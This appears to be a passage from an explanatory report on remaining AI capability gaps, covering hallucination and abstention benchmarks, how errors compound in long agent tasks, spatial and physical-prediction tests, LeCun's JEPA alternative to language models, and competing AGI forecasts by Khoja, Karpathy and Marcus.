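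GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 29% correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers (36%) because it declined to answer 35%. When Wei and colleagues asked models how confident they were, all of them were overconfident, though larger models were less so. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, a model's most common answer was more likely to be right the more often the model gave it. For o1-preview, the frequency of that answer roughly matched its accuracy, so the frequency was a useful measure of the model's uncertainty.

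OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The last three rows below show the results under different penalties.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −201 | −56 |

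The older model, o4-mini, would rank first by a small margin on accuracy alone, but it was almost three times as likely to give a false answer.

Larger models were still overconfident when told the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how it would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when it was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

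AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced in November 2025, builds a penalty into its main score. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without tools, and the instructions tell them that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

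hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or left unanswered, not the share of its answers that are false. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one with 10 right, 45 wrong and 45 unanswered has a rate of 50%.

The table lists some leading models in order of release. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, reported GPT-5.5's 57% accuracy, and arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes the model's hallucination rate. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The last column is derived from the published scores.

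| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

The Fable 5.2 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the table probably understates the improvement.

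Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, but it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Carbon must have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, at most about two-thirds. Otherwise its net score would have been among the top three, which were all Fable 5.2 at different settings.

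Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would drop from 67 to about 43. The score of a model that answered 60% of questions correctly and had a 4% hallucination rate would drop only from 58 to 55. However, Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

### What web search repairs and what it leaves

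Web search fills many gaps in a model's knowledge. With it, GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the practical maximum because about 3% of the questions are faulty. OpenAI also tested models on FActScore, which checks each fact in a long answer. Its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show that search lowered the error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 3.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5-thinking.

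Search helps less when a model has to explain specialised material. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used three-round conversations to ask models for cited answers about court cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and for help with programming. For the cited answers, an AI judge looked up and read the sources, in full where necessary, and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. Such a claim could still be true, so the hallucination rates are not shares of false statements.

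With search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Hallucinations remained, including on research questions.

| Model | Faulty references, without and with search | Claims their source didn't support, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

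Search removed most of the invented references, but many claims still did not match their sources. One answer cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although its designers had required answers that don't change. The mismatches arose partly because the models could not open PDF files, the format of many research papers. Search also failed to help on some kinds of work, such as programming, where Opus 4.5's rate rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. The judge agreed with human readers on only about 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so small differences mean little.

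Search also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, a model graded only on right or wrong answers still scores best by guessing. Search cannot find some answers, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public.

### How errors add up over a long task

A rare error matters little in a single answer but can ruin a long task. If errors are independent and any error makes the task fail, an agent that is 99% reliable per step has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps. The same arithmetic applies to exact match on a long answer.

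| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model with one-tenth the error rate can complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a single-question test, the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy would hardly be visible.

Real tasks differ from this calculation because an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors without raising false alarms, and the agent repeats any step that fails the check, an error survives about once in 1,000 steps instead of once in 100. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, although the model is no better at any single step. Programmers already use automatic tests in this way.

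An early mistake can cause later ones. In the conversations Fan and colleagues studied, 3% to 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Hallucination rates rose from one round to the next in tasks that required citations, but fell in programming, where later requests tended to be narrower. If an agent saves a false claim in its notes, the claim could reappear long after the conversation has ended.

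A model's checks on its own work are also imperfect, because it may make the same mistake twice. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers in the table follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
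| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models but only a third from Opus 4.5, which evidently repeated more of its errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged only on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

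Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. An agent in the middle of a long task still needs that answer, so it has to search, try another method or ask someone. An outside check, such as running a program, is also less likely to share the model's mistakes.

### Whether reliability comes with general capability

Reliability would not be a separate obstacle to general intelligence if it improved automatically as models became more capable, and much of the evidence suggests that it does. Fan and colleagues found that, without search, average hallucination rates fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini, 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for the newer GPT-5.2. A little reasoning also lowered GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions from 46% to 29%, though further reasoning did not lower it consistently. On AA-Omniscience, the best models now answer far fewer questions incorrectly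 than the best models of 2025 did.

But most of that improvement on AA-Omniscience could come from greater knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5, but it was no more likely to say it didn't know the answers to the rest. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy might come from its large size, whereas Claude led on the net score because it hallucinated less. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that a high score on general tests did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

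LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has the third-lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' current results, at 8%. OpenAI uses Māori to explain how this can happen. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern using 350 short questions. Models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones, so partial knowledge can make overconfidence worse.

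*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict one's own failures as independent of raw capability, and argues that each needs its own tests. That is a good reason to measure them separately, but defining them as independent of capability does not show that they improve independently of it.

Gaps in knowledge and lapses in reasoning seem to shrink as models become more capable, while overconfidence depends more on what developers reward. Overconfidence is therefore a separate problem, but probably a more tractable one than continual learning. Some models already have low hallucination rates, and penalties and simple checks reduce false answers without a new kind of model. The harder cases are long, open-ended tasks whose intermediate steps are difficult to check. In these tasks, an agent has to recognise which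 of its own conclusions need another look, and tests of short factual questions barely measure this ability.

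## Perception, world models and the dispute over what further scaling will supply

In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott named visual processing and continual learning as the two largest gaps between GPT-5 and general intelligence. GPT-5 scored four of the ten points for vision in the AGI score. They expected ordinary research to gain the remaining points, whereas the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought that machines would need a different kind of model to understand the physical world. Results from 2026 mostly support Khoja and Hiscott on questions about space and, so far, LeCun on questions about physics.

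### Reasoning about space

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tasks adapted from psychology. In five of them, the model watches a walk through an unfamiliar place and must then judge directions or distances, choose the right map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The other ten are small puzzles, such as recognising a rotated shape or predicting where the water will be in a tilted bottle. The best models of 2024 did little better than chance on the walks. On the puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.8% and GPT-4o scored 40.1%, against about 23% for guessing. Both reached about 65% when the researchers replaced the pictures with grids of text characters, although some of the text versions were easier.

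Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, where people average 88.9%. They gave GPT-4o's score as 43.8%. That figure may be Claude's, but the improvement is large either way.

In MindCube, a test of a related skill, the model sees a few photographs of a place and answers questions about where things are and how the scene would look from another position. People score about 95% on a sample of the questions, according to Epoch AI. Khoja and Hiscott reported 38.8% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5. *Spatial-TTT* (March 2026) reported 63.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on a smaller version of the test and 76.2% for a model designed for spatial tasks.

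General models then improved quickly. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 vision benchmarks, including the smaller MindCube. Astra scored 89.6 on reasoning about 3D scenes and multiple views, compared with 77.2 for the next best model and 94.1 for people.

Astra did much worse when it had to infer something that a scene only implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 such questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a person stopped chasing a bus. The last row of the table comes from this test, and the others come from Rasheed and colleagues.

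| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Inferring what a scene does not show | 53.6 | 93.1 |

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 25 models by cause. Misperceiving something visible caused 53% of them, failing to infer something hidden caused 41%, and faulty logic caused only 5%. Vision was also the main source of errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. Letting models reason more and giving them tools to manipulate the images helped only modestly.

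The human score of 93.1% is somewhat inflated, because Guo and colleagues kept only the 15% of draft questions whose answers every reviewer accepted. People would agree less often about ordinary scenes. This selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points, but the gap is closing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 30.0%, and Scale Labs now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of Astra's score.

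Progress is also uneven on long visual puzzles. In *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), Astra solved 80% of the tasks that involved manipulating or simulating objects in space, but no more than 13.3% in any of the other three categories. Its overall score rose from 5% at low reasoning effort to 26.7% at maximum effort, so extra reasoning helps much more with these puzzles than with the quick judgements in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

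Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported that most leading models scored below the average three-year-old on a set of basic visual tasks. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many image problems that 2025 models could not, but still judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as young children's. It suggested that better results might require new architectures. Astra's spatial scores came three months later. OpenAI has not disclosed how it achieved them, so they could reflect a new architecture or just more and better training.

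### Predicting what happens next

A person who sees a ball roll behind a wall expects it to come out on the other side. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested such expectations with simulated videos of about ten seconds. The videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other.

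Each scene has four videos. In one example, a silver ball rolls along a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. For each path, one video shows the ball rolling straight on and another shows it changing course. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when it is blocked. A model therefore can't succeed by treating one kind of movement as less plausible regardless of the path.

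The majority vote of three people was correct for 96.4% of the videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best language model tested, scored 55.6%, where guessing would give 50%. That score is the best of several runs, so it overstates the model's typical accuracy.

There do not seem to be published IntPhys 2 scores for the leading models of late 2026, but a related test, Physion++, gives some idea of progress. It includes pairs of videos in which the objects start from the same positions but differ in a hidden property, such as friction, that changes the outcome. To get a pair right, a model has to predict both outcomes. *PhysMind* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of the pairs right, about the same as random guessing (22.9%). Models of Astra's generation might do better, since GPT-5.5 was far behind Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

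### LeCun's argument and his alternative

LeCun led AI research at Meta for many years. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that he was leaving to start a company that would pursue human-level intelligence without relying on language models. He argues that predicting the next token works well for language because text consists of discrete symbols from a fixed list, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable.

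A simple example shows what can go wrong when a network predicts images directly. Suppose a ball reaches a fork and rolls left or right with equal probability. The network predicts the brightness of two spots, where 1 means the ball is there and 0 means it isn't, and training minimises the squared error.

- If the network always predicts "left", its error is 0 half the time and 1² + 1² = 2 the other half, so the average is 1.
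- If it predicts 0.5 for both spots, its error is always 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

When a ball is equally likely to go left or right, training a model to predict images favours a picture of two half-visible balls, a scene that never occurs. A language model would give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each and pick one.

LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a second encoder does the same for a part withheld from the first. A predictor network then estimates the second summary from the first, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the actual summary. Because training never compares pixels, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details. However, they could also make prediction trivial by giving every video the same summary. Meta's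 video version, V-JEPA, discourages this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

Researchers test such a model on physics by measuring its prediction error during a video. If the model understands the scene, its error should be larger when something impossible happens. Bordes and colleagues, who also worked at Meta, compared both kinds of model.

| Model | Type | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
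|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model with video input | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| V-JEPA | Joint-embedding | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Joint-embedding | 87.2% | 57.5% |

The joint-embedding models did far better on the original test, which used simple scenes. This advantage almost disappeared on IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. With about 1,000 videos, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. V-JEPA 2 was ahead on the hardest scenes (59.4% to 54.5%) and behind on the easiest (54.0% to 64.4%). These results support LeCun's criticism of language models more than they support his alternative.

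A single judgment of a whole video also can't show when a model loses track of an object. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) uses a more direct method. Once an object is hidden, the researchers have the predictor fill in the hidden region, then check whether the result is closer to a scene that still contains the object or one that doesn't. They repeat this about every quarter of a second.

LeCun's argument explains why predicting pixels is inefficient, but it does not prove that a model trained mainly on tokens can never learn physics. The two half-visible balls result from predicting an average, which modern image generators avoid by producing one possible picture at a time. Software can also convert images into tokens.

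### Learning from few examples

People can often learn a new game in a few minutes. ARC-AGI-3 measures this ability, called sample efficiency, by counting the actions a player takes. The best competition entry of 2025 solved only about a quarter of the puzzles in the previous version of the test, but Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every ARC-AGI-3 level when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

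Astra's notes suggest how it did this. ARC Prize observed that it wrote them in a compact notation. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. When ARC Prize let it run its own code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and the guards' patrols, and wrote one more to check its predictions against what happened.

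These are world models in the ordinary sense, since Astra used them to predict the results of its actions and to plan. They are evidence against any claim that systems built on language models can't form such models in unfamiliar settings. But they do not refute LeCun's argument about continuous, noisy input, because the games gave Astra a grid of coloured cells, the kind of discrete information that he says suits language models.

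The harder step is getting from a video or photograph to a model of this kind. PhysMind's own system turns a video into a simulation and runs it to predict what happens next. It got 27.1% of the Physion++ pairs right, only about four points better than guessing. *Spatial Harness* (2026) builds a scene in a physics engine for a language model to reason about. With this help, GPT-5.4-mini scored 59.6% on MindCube, and the best of the four models tested scored 72.7%. None of the four was a leading model, so Astra might make better use of such a system.

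Counting actions leaves out what Astra had already learned from its training text. But LeCun doubts that children learn from little data either. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. If he is right, children and language models differ mainly in the kind of data they learn from rather than the amount.

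### Which gaps need a breakthrough

Khoja and Hiscott sorted the advances that AI might need into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering makes steady improvements with known methods. A "standard breakthrough" is comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as pretrained transformers did. They put none of the advances in this last category.

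| Gap | What they expected it to need | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Ordinary engineering | Near human level on spatial tests, far below it on inferring what a scene implies |
| Physical prediction | Ordinary engineering | GPT-5.5 at chance on matched pairs |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Ordinary engineering | Astra learned new games with fewer actions than most people |
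| Hearing and speech | Ordinary engineering | Best score of 60% on a test of spoken conversation |
| Avoiding hallucinations | Ordinary engineering | Fewer false answers, but many models still overconfident |
| Long-term memory storage | Standard breakthrough | Some success in small models, no demonstrated solution in a leading one |

They also considered speed and the remaining weaknesses in working memory to be ordinary engineering problems. They argued that models' difficulties with on-the-spot reasoning came from perception. Top models had scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they were given the problems as text, and simply enlarging a grid puzzle had made models much worse at it. Astra's results fit this explanation, since it reasoned very well about grids but still misread many ordinary scenes.

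Their expectations have held up best for spatial and on-the-spot reasoning. They had a weaker case from the start for expecting better physical prediction, writing only that large improvements "would not surprise" them, because general progress tends to raise many scores at once. By August 2026, general progress had not clearly raised scores for physical prediction.

The classification is also hard to test because it has no rule for telling ordinary engineering from a breakthrough, and outsiders can't see which of the two raised scores.

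### Khoja's forecast

Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a public model will have an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This implies that if no public model reaches that score by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance that one will do so in the following two years.

The forecast depends heavily on continual learning. To pass 95%, even a model with perfect scores on everything else would need more than half the points for long-term memory storage.

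Khoja later reshared the article, commenting that the latest models had made him "more confident in the forecast". He left the probabilities unchanged, so he was not predicting an earlier date. His comment can't be checked against the score because the last published figure is still GPT-5's 57%.

### Karpathy, Marcus and the meaning of AGI

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He said that AGI was about a decade away and criticised "over-predictions in the industry". He thought agents could not yet do the work of an employee because they were not intelligent enough, handled images and computers poorly, and did not remember what people told them. He expected all of these problems to be solved, but thought it would take about ten years.

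This list closely resembles Khoja and Hiscott's, so part of the difference in dates comes from the definitions. Karpathy still uses an early OpenAI definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. A model could reach 95% on the AGI score and still not meet that definition, because the score leaves out physical skill and does not measure performance in a job. The two sides also disagree on a factual question, how quickly more research will fix known weaknesses. Since Karpathy spoke, models have improved quickly at computer use and freelance work, but less at lasting memory, which he also named.

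Differing definitions of AGI explain less of the disagreement with Gary Marcus, because he and Khoja co-wrote the paper that introduced the AGI score. Marcus wants AI systems to use explicit symbols and rules because he considers neural networks unreliable outside the range of their training examples. In a bet with Miles Brundage, he predicted that AI would manage fewer than eight of the ten varied tasks they had set by the end of 2027.

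Marcus believed in September 2026 that Astra's notation supported his position. It is evidence for him if he is claiming that AI systems need explicit symbolic models. But Astra developed the notation itself while playing, which is evidence against him if he is claiming that designers have to build those models in. Whether such models remain reliable outside games is an empirical question.

Some other disagreements are almost entirely about words. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in September 2025 that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. A system that proves famous conjectures but can't remember yesterday's conversation might fulfil his prediction while scoring no more than 90% on Khoja's scale.

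LeCun would still disagree with Khoja and Hiscott if everyone used the same definition, because they expect the current approach to learn how physical scenes unfold and he does not. IntPhys 2 and the matched pairs of Physion++ could help settle this if researchers ran the newest models on unpublished videos. A score near human level would count strongly against LeCun's view, provided the developer disclosed enough about the model to rule out a component like the one he proposes.
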